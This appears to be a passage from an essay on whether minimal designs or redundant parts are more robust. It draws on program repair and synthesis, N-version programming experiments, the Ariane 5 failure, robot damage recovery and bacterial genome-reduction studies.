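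Padhi and colleagues found that the tools did worse as the language they could write programs in became richer. A richer language takes longer to search and contains more programs that fit the examples but violate the specification. They addressed this by searching several languages of different richness together. The bound on short programs depends on the number of candidates, which is smaller in a restricted language.

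Automatic repair tools usually have no full specification to check against, so they look for a change to a faulty program that makes all its tests pass. GenProg, one of the best-known, was reported to have repaired 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard (2015) examined these repairs in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and judged only two correct. Many did not pass the tests and had been accepted because of mistakes in the testing set-up. Most of the repairs by GenProg and two similar tools amounted to deleting functionality from the program, and some of the deletions introduced security vulnerabilities.

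Qi and colleagues built a repair tool called Kali that can only delete code. It produced at least as many correct repairs as each of the three earlier tools, and at least as many repairs that passed the tests. If a feature causes the only test failure and no other test uses it, deleting the feature is an easy way to pass. None of the three earlier tools was designed to find the smallest program, so weak tests are the main problem here.

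The same goes for missing checks in code written by language models, since users usually ask for a working program, not the shortest one. *BaxBench* (Vero et al., 2025) had models write the server side of web applications, then ran functional tests followed by attacks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that had passed the functional tests. The *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, from Veracode, a company that sells security testing, covers tasks where the program had to clean up users' text before showing it on a web page. The models' code failed to do this safely in 86% of cases. Both results concern models from 2025 or earlier. They show that code can pass functional tests without the checks needed for hostile input, but they don't compare short programs with long ones.

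### When an assumption about the environment fails

A logical specification can cover infinitely many situations and still leave some of a controller's behaviour unconstrained. Reactive synthesis generates a controller from a specification of how it must respond to its surroundings, often in the form "if these assumptions always hold, then these guarantees always hold". Once an assumption has failed, the controller satisfies this specification whatever it does next.

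Take a single-lane bridge with a sensor and a traffic light at each end. The assumption is that cars never arrive at both ends in the same second. The guarantees are that an arriving car gets a green light at once and that the two lights are never green together. At least three controllers satisfy this specification:

| Controller | Cars arrive at both ends | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Each sensor wired directly to its own light | both lights green | works normally |
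| The same, but a car at the first end keeps the second light red | only the first light green | works normally |
| Direct wiring, plus a memory of the first double arrival | both lights green | both lights stay green for good |

The direct wiring is the smallest controller, and it could cause a collision. The second controller adds a little logic that prevents the collision. The third is also larger than the direct wiring, but it is far more dangerous.

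Robust synthesis adds requirements for what happens after an assumption fails. In *Synthesizing Robust Systems*, Bloem, Greimel, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2009) look for the controller with the lowest ratio of its own errors to the environment's errors. This criterion excludes the controller with the memory, which makes endless errors after a single double arrival. But if every broken guarantee counts as one error, the criterion doesn't distinguish between the other two controllers. The direct wiring breaks the rule against two green lights, and the second controller breaks the guarantee of an immediate green. A designer would have to give two green lights more weight as an error, or forbid them under all circumstances. As with the lamp controller, that stricter specification would rule out the smallest design.

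*Resilience to Intermittent Assumption Violations in Reactive Synthesis* (Ehlers and Topcu, 2014) is about synthesizing controllers that keep their guarantees when the environment occasionally violates the assumptions, provided that it behaves properly for long enough in between. No controller of any size can do this for the bridge, because the guarantees contradict each other when two cars arrive at once. The specification has to let one car wait.

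## Which kinds of redundancy help against an unforeseen challenge

Parts that the tests don't need are worth keeping only if some of them help when conditions change. That depends mostly on whether a spare part fails for the same reasons as the part it backs up.

### Three copies and a vote

Duplication is the easiest kind of redundancy to analyse. Three identical copies of a controller run side by side, and a voter passes on any output that at least two of them agree on. Let R be the probability that one copy gives the right output. Suppose for now that the copies fail independently, so that one copy's failure makes the others no more likely to fail. The majority is right in two cases:

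1. All three copies are right. The probability is R³.
2. Exactly two are right. Any of the three can be the one that fails, so the probability is 3R²(1 − R).

If three copies each work independently with probability R, a majority vote among them is correct with probability 3R² − 2R³. With R = 0.9 this is 0.972, which cuts the failure rate from 10% to 2.8%. With R = 0.4 it is 0.352, which is worse than a single copy. The difference between three copies and one is R(1 − R)(2R − 1), so voting helps only when R is above one half.

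That threshold matters because R is the reliability under current conditions. A controller might be right 99.9% of the time in familiar conditions but only 40% of the time in unfamiliar ones, where a vote would be less reliable than a single controller.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose each copy still fails 10% of the time, but a shared cause, such as a power cut, disables all three at once 2% of the time.

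1. Let q be the probability that a copy fails when no shared cause strikes. Then 0.02 + 0.98q = 0.10, so q is about 0.082.
2. In the absence of a shared cause, the vote goes wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³, or about 1.9%.
3. The whole system therefore fails with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.019, or about 3.9%.

The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Part of the 10% that strikes all copies | Three copies fail | Five copies fail |
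|---|---|---|
| none | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 2 points | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| 5 points | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| all 10 points | 10% | 10% |

Adding copies reduces only the independent part. If the whole 10% is shared, they gain nothing.

Identical programs do the same thing with the same input, so an unforeseen input that defeats one copy typically defeats them all. Three copies of the counting program from the corridor example would all turn back too early in a ten-cell corridor, and voting among them would not correct the error. Copies help against damage that strikes one at a time, such as the stray bit flips in the lamp controller. But even in hardware, a weakness in the design can defeat all the copies. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three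 parts of a triple system.

### Versions written by different people

If copies of a program share their mistakes, one possible remedy is to have different people each write their own version. Software engineers call this N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. The versions run on the same input, and a voter compares their outputs.

Sometimes detecting that the versions disagree is enough. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on the wings. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg, and a disagreement turned the lights red. Voting is harder, because the system has to continue with the right answer.

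Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that they wouldn't remove the same mistake from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

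Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If the versions had failed independently, at their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight versions failed.

The published counts also show how much a vote would have helped. The table averages over all 2,925 ways of choosing three versions from the 27:

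| System | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One version | about 700 |
| Three versions voting, if failures were independent | about 1 |
| Three versions voting, with the failures that occurred | about 37 |

Voting made failures about 19 times rarer, but it would have made them more than 600 times rarer if the versions had failed independently. Any one of the six versions that never failed would have been more reliable alone than the average trio, although the acceptance tests could not have identified those six, because all 27 versions passed.

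About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer handled an angle of zero but forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. These are natural mistakes in the difficult parts of a problem, and people can make them independently.

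Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students attacked the experiment, objecting that the problem was small, that the programmers were students working without a disciplined method, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own experiment with six versions, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before accepting the programs.

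In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that it is wrong to count identical faults, because a vote fails whenever most of the programs fail on the same input. In their experiment, faults in quite different parts of two programs often caused both to fail on the same input. They added that the Los Angeles group had published no test of independence, and that its 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the versions had little room to differ.

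The *Reply* gives only one side of the dispute, but it cites a separate check. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, analysed 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended. The group also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. The average failure rate in that experiment fell 30-fold, from 0.006 for one version to 0.0002 for three.

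So diversity partly protects against programmers' mistakes. Neither experiment tested it against unforeseen conditions, because all the versions in each experiment were written to the same specification and tested on inputs from the kind of situation it described. If a specification leaves out a situation, every version is likely to lack a rule for it, however different the programmers are.

Partial independence is also hard to rely on in a safety calculation. For the most critical failures on an airliner, regulators in practice accept no more than one per billion hours of operation (about 114,000 years). Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

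Cost used to be another obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper that people are experimenting with many versions again. But lower cost doesn't make the versions more independent, and versions from a single model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

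### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) gives the chain of events:

1. The rocket carried two identical units for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one ready to take over. Both ran the same software, almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4.
2. One function in that software aligned the sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but kept running for about 40 seconds of the flight.
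3. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the start of ignition, a value related to that speed became too large for the 16-bit number in which the alignment function tried to store it.
4. The software had no check on this conversion. The backup unit reported an error and shut down its processor, as the specification required, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.
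5. The active unit had sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the resulting aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

Someone who favours small programs can blame the alignment function. The board's first recommendation was to switch it off immediately after lift-off, and more generally to run only needed software functions during flight.

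Someone who favours redundancy can blame the missing check. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but they protected only four to keep the processor's load below 80%. They reasoned that the other three either had physical limits or stayed well within a safe range. They were right for Ariane 4's trajectory, where a check on this value would never have fired and so would have been redundant on every flight the software had made.

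Either change alone would have prevented the failure:

| Alignment continues after lift-off | Conversion has a check | This failure |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | avoided |
| no | yes | avoided |
| yes | yes | avoided |
| yes | no | occurred |

The smallest software that meets Ariane 5's requirements is in the first row. It has neither the alignment function nor the check, and it would have been safe from this fault. Ariane 4 needed the alignment function for a short time after lift-off but did not need the check, so the smallest software for Ariane 4 is in the last row, and that is the combination that flew on Ariane 5.

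The alignment function had itself been included to handle an unlikely event. If Ariane 4's countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the function let the crew restart it without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that nobody wanted to change software that worked well. That caution is reasonable in itself, since removing code can also introduce faults.

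The duplicate unit did not help and may have contributed to the loss. Shutting a unit down after any error makes sense if a random hardware fault caused the error and a healthy unit can take over. The board traced the shutdown rule to a culture of preparing only for random hardware failures. It recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data.

A backup written by a different team might have survived, but that team would probably have worked from the same specification, which required the shutdown and left out Ariane 5's trajectory. Testing was a more certain remedy. The board found that the fault would have appeared if the supplier had fed simulated signals for the new trajectory into the unit on the ground.

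### A repertoire to choose from

The two corridor solutions fail in different conditions, one when the corridor is longer and the other when it contains a false mark. A robot that ran both and compared them would detect that they disagreed, but not which was right. It could do better by trying one and then the other, if a signal from outside the controllers showed whether it had reached the real B.

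Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used this idea to help a six-legged robot recover from injury. (The journal *Nature* published the work in 2015.) They first built a store of different gaits in simulation:

1. Describe each gait by the share of time that each of the six legs touches the ground. With five possible values per leg, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 types of gait.
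2. Pick a stored gait at random, alter a copy of it slightly, and simulate the result.
3. Store the new gait if it is the first of its type or faster than the one already stored for that type.

After 40 million repetitions, which took about two weeks on one computer, the store held about 13,000 gaits. When the real robot is damaged, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures its actual speed with an onboard camera. It then revises the predictions for that gait and similar ones, and tries again. It stops when a gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed now predicted for any gait.

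Cully and colleagues compared this method with a standard gait that a person had designed. The median speeds, in metres per second, were:

| Condition | Standard gait | Best gait found |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

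In the four conditions with a shortened, unpowered or missing leg, the robot typically needed about a minute and eight trials to recover. A robotic arm with eight joints recovered from 14 kinds of damage in less than two minutes each.

A search for the single fastest gait would have kept only one of the 13,000. The others are redundant while the robot is intact, but this redundancy is degeneracy rather than duplication, because the gaits depend on different legs even though they all make the robot walk. When the robot lost a middle leg, for example, it could still find good gaits among those that had hardly used that leg.

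The standard gait is a weak baseline because it couldn't adapt at all. But Cully and colleagues also tried a search without the stored gaits, which directly adjusted the 36 numbers that define a gait, and it found no gait that worked. This is good evidence that the repertoire contributed something beyond the ability to experiment. Cully went on to develop quality-diversity optimisation, a family of methods that build large repertoires of this kind. A biographical note in *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) credits these methods with enabling legged robots to learn to walk in every direction and to adapt to damage.

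### Different solutions or just several

The robot experiment doesn't separate the benefit of having many gaits from the benefit of having different ones. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) came closer in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, using simulated walking and running bodies. They trained five policies at once in a single, unchanging environment. Each policy earned the usual reward for the task and, if its score was close to the best achievable, a bonus for reaching states that distinguished it from the other four. Without the condition on the score, a policy could earn the bonus by doing something unusual but useless.

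The researchers then changed the environment by adding an obstacle, pushing on a joint, or temporarily switching off some of the motors. Each policy had one attempt, and they kept the one that scored highest. For comparison, they trained five policies with a standard method that didn't reward such differences, and a single policy.

The five standard policies did better than the single one in all but one combination of body and disturbance. The five different policies often did better than the five standard ones, and never did worse. This is close to a direct comparison between duplication and degeneracy, although the standard policies weren't exact copies. The results come from only three training runs per method.

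For one body, Kumar and colleagues reported how each policy scored as the push on a joint grew stronger. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Force | Best policy | Its score | Score of policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −72 | −72 |
| 100 | 5 | −84 | −84 |
| 300 | 1 | −223 | −424 |
| 500 | 3 | −284 | −670 |
| 700 | 3 | −770 | −914 |
| 900 | 2 | −1,238 | −1,283 |

Keeping only the policy that performed best under normal conditions would have meant keeping policy 5, which was the second worst of the five at a force of 300. At 900, all five did badly, and choosing among them made little difference.

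### What the repertoire must already contain

Choosing from a repertoire helps only if something in it works. Kumar and colleagues state this precisely for their method. With enough policies, their theory covers a new environment if the best behaviour there meets two conditions:

- It also scores within a fixed margin of the best possible score in the training environment.
- It produces the same movements in both environments.

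A fallen tree across a forest path can meet both conditions, because the way round was always available and only slightly longer. If the only way through scored very badly in training, the theory gives no guarantee. In the experiments, only the small disturbances met the conditions, and all the methods failed most of the tests with large ones.

A wider margin would cover more environments but would also include policies that do worse in normal conditions. Cully and colleagues set no such margin and store the fastest gait of each type, even if it is slow. This helps when the fast types all depend on a leg that has broken.

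The number of alternatives needed can also grow quickly with the number of failures. Suppose every usable gait needs four legs and can spare the other two. Three gaits are then enough to survive the loss of any single leg, if no two spare the same leg. Surviving the loss of any two legs takes 15 gaits, one for each possible pair, and no number of gaits is enough if three legs are lost.

Cully and colleagues' method is attractive largely because it doesn't require a list of possible injuries. They did have to choose how gaits should vary, and they used the time each leg spends on the ground, which is sensible for a robot that may lose a leg. The exact choice seems to matter less than one might expect, since the results were similar when they drew six measures at random from a list of 63. But all 63 described how the robot moved, so a repertoire built from them would help less against a fault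 such as a bad camera, which would give the robot wrong measurements of how well each gait was working.

The system must also survive its failed attempts. A walking robot can survive eight of them, but Ariane 5 broke up little more than two seconds after its measuring units shut down, leaving little time to try alternatives.

### Robust to expected trouble

The five policies and the 13,000 gaits help against some surprises more than others. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle argue that this unevenness is general in systems that engineers or natural selection have optimised for high output in the face of a hazard. They argue that such systems become robust to the disturbances they are designed for but very sensitive to unanticipated disturbances and design flaws.

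Their standard example is a forest. A spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits, and the planner wants as many trees as possible to survive. The best layouts divide the forest with firebreaks, concentrated where sparks are most common.

A single row of 120 trees with five firebreaks is enough to show the problem. Suppose one spark falls each year, always somewhere among the first 60 trees. The layout that loses the fewest trees has firebreaks after trees 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60. A planner with no idea where sparks fall might put one after every 20 trees instead. The average numbers of trees lost are:

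| Where the spark falls | Firebreaks placed for the first 60 trees | Firebreaks every 20 trees |
|---|---|---|
| First 60 trees, as expected | 12 | 20 |
| Anywhere in the row | 36 | 20 |
| Last 60 trees | 60 | 20 |

Both layouts have the same amount of protection, five firebreaks, but they differ in how closely the planner fitted those firebreaks to past sparks.

*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* solves a version of the forest model exactly and shows that a planner who gives extra weight to very large losses can rule out losing the whole forest by giving up at most a few per cent of the average yield. In the row of trees, even spacing has a similar effect. It reduces the number of trees left after an expected spark from 108 to 100, or about 7%, but no spark can burn more than 20. This suggests that the fragility comes from optimising the average and that a different goal would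 reduce it. The paper only conjectures that such designs also cope better with design errors and changed patterns of sparks.

A rival theory, self-organised criticality, explains large disasters without optimisation. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) describes the theory's forest model, in which trees sprout at random and simple rules alone bring the system to a state where fires of all sizes occur. If the theory is right for some real systems, large failures in them are not evidence that anyone fitted the protection too closely to past problems.

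The evidence from biology is suggestive. *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms* (Nayak, Salim and colleagues, 2008) analysed three mathematical models of how cells control their division. The fragile mechanisms included targets of cancer drugs then in trials. Carlson and Doyle's theory predicts a mixture of robust and fragile parts, but many other theories would predict it too.

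### What extra parts cost

Every protective part can fail, and some, such as the voter in the three-copy system, create new ways for the whole system to fail. If the system depends on a single voter, three copies with R = 0.9 are more reliable than one only if the voter's reliability is above 0.9 / 0.972, or about 0.926. With R = 0.99, the voter's reliability must be above about 0.9903.

Protective parts also interact with the parts they protect. In the six-version experiment by Avizienis's group, a recovery mechanism repaired a failed program by replacing its internal values with values from the other versions. This works only if all the versions keep the same set of values. One disagreement between versions arose because a programmer had added a variable that the mechanism neither checked nor corrected. The group then banned such variables. The ban makes recovery easier but makes the versions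 more alike, even though their differences were the reason for having several.

Living things have a comparable weakness. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) notes that an organism can tolerate large changes in its environment and still die if a toxin or a microbe damages the regulatory mechanism that makes it tolerant. *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in biology, offers a rule for deciding when a new component is worth having: the conditions it protects against must outweigh, in frequency and impact, those to which it makes the system more vulnerable. The rule is sensible but hard to apply to unforeseen conditions, because nobody knows how frequent they are. (Extra code also enlarges a program's attack surface, so in software the second list includes deliberate attacks.)

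Redundancy can hide the faults it tolerates. Suppose that one of three voting copies breaks and always gives the wrong answer, but nobody notices because the other two outvote it. The trio is now right only when both of the others are. With R = 0.9, that probability is 0.81, so the trio has become less reliable than a single working copy. An idle backup can also fail unnoticed. If it has a 1% chance of failing each month and nobody ever checks it, the chance that it has failed after five years is about 45%. If someone checks it every year and repairs it when necessary, the chance that it is out of order averages about 6%.

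Upkeep includes checks of this kind and keeping the spare parts suited to the system as it changes. When a specification changes, somebody has to update all N versions of a program. If they update only two of three, the voter compares outputs from programs that follow different specifications. The store of gaits is specific to one robot design, so a new design requires another 40 million simulations.

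## Evidence from evolution: unused code and small genomes

Unlike an engineer, evolution cannot choose to maintain a spare part, so an unused instruction or gene lasts only if it barely reduces reproduction or if the programs or organisms carrying it leave more offspring than those without it. Evolved programs and genomes therefore show which extra parts survive without deliberate maintenance, and experiments that delete those parts show what they contributed.

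### Why evolved programs grow

Programs evolved by genetic programming often get longer without getting better, because they accumulate instructions that have no effect. Researchers call this growth "bloat". One explanation, the protection hypothesis, is that useless instructions make mutations less likely to damage the useful ones, because more of the mutations fall on code that has no effect.

Suppose that a program has 20 essential instructions and that any change to one of them is fatal. If every offspring receives exactly one mutation at a random position, its chance of escaping harm equals the share of its instructions that are unused. If each instruction instead has its own 1% chance of mutating, all 20 essential ones stay intact with probability 0.99^20, however many others there are:

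| Program length | One mutation per program | 1% chance per instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 82% |
| 40 | 50% | 82% |
| 200 | 90% | 82% |

Under the first rule, a program of 200 instructions leaves 1.8 times as many working offspring as one of 40. After ten generations, it has about 357 times as many working descendants. Under the second rule, the extra 160 instructions make no difference.

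*The Struggle for Existence* (Stevenson, 2023) reports the same contrast in a simulation. Agents move about a grid, eat what grows there and reproduce if they can. Each agent carries a program of up to 27 instructions for looking, moving and reproducing. Programs whose agents reproduce more become more common, without anyone scoring them.

Selection normally removes useless instructions because they waste part of an agent's turn. In one setting, however, reproduction used no resources and every agent starved during its first turn, which had room for two instructions. The best program was "reproduce, move", and any instructions after those two never ran.

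The two-instruction program took over first. After 20,000 generations, longer programs that did exactly the same thing displaced it. Stevenson then changed the mutation rule so that each instruction mutated independently, and the longer programs no longer had an advantage.

A rough estimate shows how much protection was available. One offspring in 30 received a mutation. If every mutation had hit an existing instruction and any change to the first two had been harmful, the short program would have lost one offspring in 30, and a program of 27 instructions only one in 405. (The real difference was smaller, because some mutations added an instruction after the first two, which did no harm.)

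There are other explanations of bloat. One is that if the unused part of a program can contain anything, far more long programs than short ones produce a given behaviour, so a random search tends to drift towards length. The ant controllers with unused states were common for a similar reason. Another explanation involves crossover, in which two parent programs exchange pieces. Removing a large piece usually destroys something essential, while inserting one into unused code does no harm, so surviving offspring tend to be longer.

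Stevenson's simulation had no crossover, so the second explanation can't apply to it. The counting explanation implies that long programs should have had an advantage under both mutation rules, so it can't explain why that advantage disappeared. But the published comparison shows one representative run of a very small system, and other causes may still matter in ordinary genetic programming.

Programs can also grow because the extra instructions are useful. When reproducing used a lot of resources and agents ran one instruction per turn, the winning programs had one "reproduce" instruction followed by more and more moves, until they filled the available memory. The agents ran all of these moves and gathered food by doing so.

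### How much random change a program tolerates

Useless instructions are only one source of robustness to damage. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2018), Schulte, Fry and colleagues randomly copied, deleted or swapped pieces of code in 22 existing programs. They changed only code that the tests run, since changes elsewhere could not have affected the results. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed every test, and the figure for the least tolerant program was 21.2%.

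Weak tests can't be the whole explanation. Four small sorting programs still tolerated about 27% of the changes when their tests ran every instruction. Schulte and colleagues inspected 35 surviving variants of one sorting program by hand, and all sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, ten differed only in internal values that didn't affect the result, and six did unnecessary work.

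Much of this tolerance exists because a task has many correct solutions. Quicksort, a common sorting method, divides a list in two and sorts each part separately. If a mutation swaps the order in which it sorts the parts, the program runs differently but gives the same answer, and it needs no redundant code to do so.

To see whether tolerance could increase, Schulte and colleagues put a short sorting program through 250 rounds of mutation, keeping only variants that passed the tests. The variants became more tolerant but also longer. When the researchers repeated the experiment and excluded any variant longer than the original, tolerance still rose, though only slightly. The experiment used a single program, so the result may not be general, but it shows that code can become more robust to damage without becoming larger.

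Claus Wilke and colleagues showed in 2001 that selection can favour tolerance of mutations over faster reproduction. They used digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. From each of 40 ancestors they evolved two populations, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that evolved at the lower rate reproduced more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. In direct competition, the faster program won at low mutation rates, but the slower one won in all 12 pairs once the rate was high enough.

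An invented example shows why. Suppose a fast program makes 1.5 copies in the time a slow one makes 1. At a low mutation rate, 90% of the fast program's copies work and 95% of the slow one's do, so the fast program produces more working copies, 1.35 to 0.95. At a high rate, those shares fall to 40% and 70%, and the slow program produces more, 0.70 to 0.60. Wilke and colleagues called this "survival of the flattest" because a program whose mutants do almost as well as it does sits on a flat part of the landscape of possible programs, while the fast program sits on a narrow peak.

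Exposing candidates to mutations during the search therefore works like varying the conditions during training. Without that exposure, the search does not select for programs that tolerate mutations.

### From damage to new conditions

These results all concern robustness to damage, which need not help in new conditions. Stevenson's long programs, for example, survived mutations better than "reproduce, move", but the long and short programs would have behaved identically in every environment as long as agents ran only two instructions. If agents had been able to run a third, the long programs would have started executing code that had never been selected for, with unpredictable results.

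Biologists nevertheless have reasons to expect robustness to mutations and robustness to the environment to be connected. Schulte and colleagues note that many causes of robustness to mutations also make an organism robust to changes in its environment, and that robustness to mutations may have arisen as a by-product of selection for environmental robustness. For example, a cell that can keep the level of a chemical steady when its food supply changes may also be able to do so when a mutation weakens one of its enzymes. But this argument starts from organisms that already cope with changing environments, so it doesn't imply that anything able to survive mutations will also cope with a new environment.

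Schulte and colleagues also planted five bugs in each of 11 programs, wrote a test for each bug, and set those tests aside. For each program, they then generated 5,000 variants that passed its original tests. For 12 of the 55 bugs, at least one variant passed the held-out test. Those 12 bugs were in eight of the 11 programs.

Mutational tolerance thus provides alternative programs, a few of which handle inputs that the original gets wrong. However, only 207 of the 55,000 variants fixed any bug, so a variant chosen at random would almost certainly not have fixed one. The count also covers only repairs, and a variant that passed the original tests could have lost a check that those tests never exercised, as the debloated programs did.

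Stevenson suggested that unused code might also be useful as raw material for later evolution, but did not test this. If it is, an organism without unused code should be slow to adapt.

### A bacterium with fewer than 500 genes

*Mycoplasma mycoides* is a parasitic bacterium with a naturally small genome. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a version of its genome from scratch and then cut it from 901 genes to 493. *Evolution of a minimal cell* (Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting cell as having the smallest genome of any organism that can be grown in pure laboratory culture.

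Cutting the genome took several attempts, as *Trimming the genomic fat* (Xu, Meier and colleagues, 2023) describes. The first design relied on what biologists already knew about the genes, and it didn't produce a living cell. The team then disabled genes at random to see which mattered. Some were "quasi-essential", meaning that a cell survives without them but grows poorly. Others formed pairs that did the same job, so the cell could lose either gene but not both. The strain that Moger-Reischer and colleagues used also kept 19 non-essential genes that made it easier to grow, so it isn't strictly minimal.

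In direct competition with the 901-gene version, the minimal cell's fitness was 53% lower. Both were tested in the favorable laboratory conditions for which the minimal cell had been built, so the loss wasn't caused by unfamiliar conditions. The designers had required the cell to survive and grow, and many of the deleted genes had helped it grow faster.

Moger-Reischer and colleagues then let four populations of each version evolve for 2,000 generations, which took 300 days. By the end, the minimal cell's average fitness was 0.998 on a scale where the unreduced ancestor scored 1. The cells could not get the deleted genes back, so they must have improved through changes to what remained. By this measure, the minimal cell adapted 39% faster than the larger one. (The larger cells had been improving too, so the minimal ones had caught up with where their rivals started, not with where they finished.)

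This counts against the idea that a genome needs spare material to adapt, at least in large populations that mutate quickly, like these. Moger-Reischer and colleagues calculate that every letter of the DNA would have mutated more than 250 times over the whole experiment, so useful mutations were never scarce, as they might be in a small population.

The experiment also shows which column of the bloat table applies to cells. Both versions had a mutation rate of about 3 per 100 million letters of DNA per generation, with no detectable difference. Removing almost half of the genes had not exposed the remaining ones to more mutations, so the deleted DNA had not been protecting them by absorbing mutations. However, the method can't detect mutations that kill the cell, and these could be more common in the minimal version because it has fewer backup genes.

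Other bacteria with reduced genomes also recover, but not always. Gifford, Suárez and Barrick (2024), in *Evolution recovers the fitness of Acinetobacter baylyi strains with large deletions*, studied six strains of a soil bacterium, each missing 17 to 47 genes. They grew the strains in a rich broth and in a minimal medium, which contains only a simple food source and salts. After about 300 generations most strains had improved, but one failed to improve in the broth and another in the minimal medium.

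The immediate harm from a deletion also depended on the medium. One strain's handicap was 32 percentage points greater in the broth, while another's was 18 points greater in the minimal medium. Testing in only one medium would have given the wrong ranking of these two deletions for the other medium.

### A strain that wins in one medium and dies in another

The minimal cell evolved in a single set of conditions, so its evolution provides little evidence about new ones. There is better evidence from *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. In *Exploring the fitness benefits of genome reduction in Escherichia coli*, Vernyik, Karcagi and colleagues (2020) deleted random stretches of its DNA and let the resulting cells compete in rich broth, which contains every nutrient they need. After five cycles of deletion and competition, they rebuilt the most reduced strain without the accidental mutations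 that had accumulated.

The rebuilt strain had six deletions and a genome only 2.5% smaller than the original's. It outcompeted the original in the broth, with a competitive fitness 1.03 times as high, and produced about 6% more cell material. But two of its deletions had removed genes for making the amino acids proline and histidine. Cells with either deletion can't live in a minimal medium, where they have to make their own amino acids.

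This is almost exactly the comparison needed to test the first claim about minimal solutions. The smaller genome did better on the fixed test, but the larger one survived a condition that the test left out. However, the broth contributed to this result as much as the deletions did, because it made the genes for making amino acids useless.

The same study shows how quickly bacteria can lose a useful part in a constant environment. *E. coli* swims with flagella, rotating tails that take a lot of resources to build. Swimming has no benefit in a shaken flask of broth, where no place is better than another, and deleting the genes for flagella raised competitive fitness by 11%. A quarter of the cells in the researchers' original stock had already lost these genes by accident. One control cycle of roughly 90 generations raised that share to three-quarters.

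Larger reductions have had very mixed effects. Xu and colleagues list several *E. coli* strains:

| Strain | Share of genome removed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| MGF-01 | 22% | better growth in minimal medium |
| Δ16 | 30% | much slower growth and an abnormal shape |
| DGF-298 | 36% | better growth in rich medium |
| Δ33a | 39% | sensitive to oxidative stress (damage from reactive forms of oxygen) |

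The amount of DNA removed is a poor guide to the outcome. MGF-01 lost nearly nine times as much DNA as Vernyik and colleagues' strain, yet it grew better than its parent in minimal medium. Its designers kept every gene that *E. coli* needs in that medium, and they removed only regions that could each be deleted alone without affecting normal growth. As with the pendulum controller, including a requirement in the specification preserved the parts needed to meet it.

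Testing for survival alone misses smaller effects. In *Indispensability of Horizontally Transferred Genes and Its Impact on Bacterial Genome Streamlining*, Karcagi, Draskovits and colleagues (2016) reduced the *E. coli* genome by up to 20%. They targeted DNA that bacteria often acquire from one another, which looks dispensable. Some of the deleted genes had allowed the cells to use particular nutrients or tolerate particular stresses. But the genes had also helped cells turn food into new cells efficiently, so losing them reduced fitness in routine conditions as well as stressful ones.

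Karcagi and colleagues looked for a compensating benefit from having less DNA to copy and found no evidence of one. The saving from deleting a short stretch is tiny compared with the harm the deletion can do. If a small genome helps a bacterium, the benefit probably comes from losing particular genes.

*Engineering a Reduced Escherichia coli Genome* compared a strain with 12 deletions to its parent in 379 growth media and identified those in which the reduced strain grew less than half as well. The differences involved sources of carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus. Such screening is a practical way to test more conditions, but it covers only the media that researchers thought to include.

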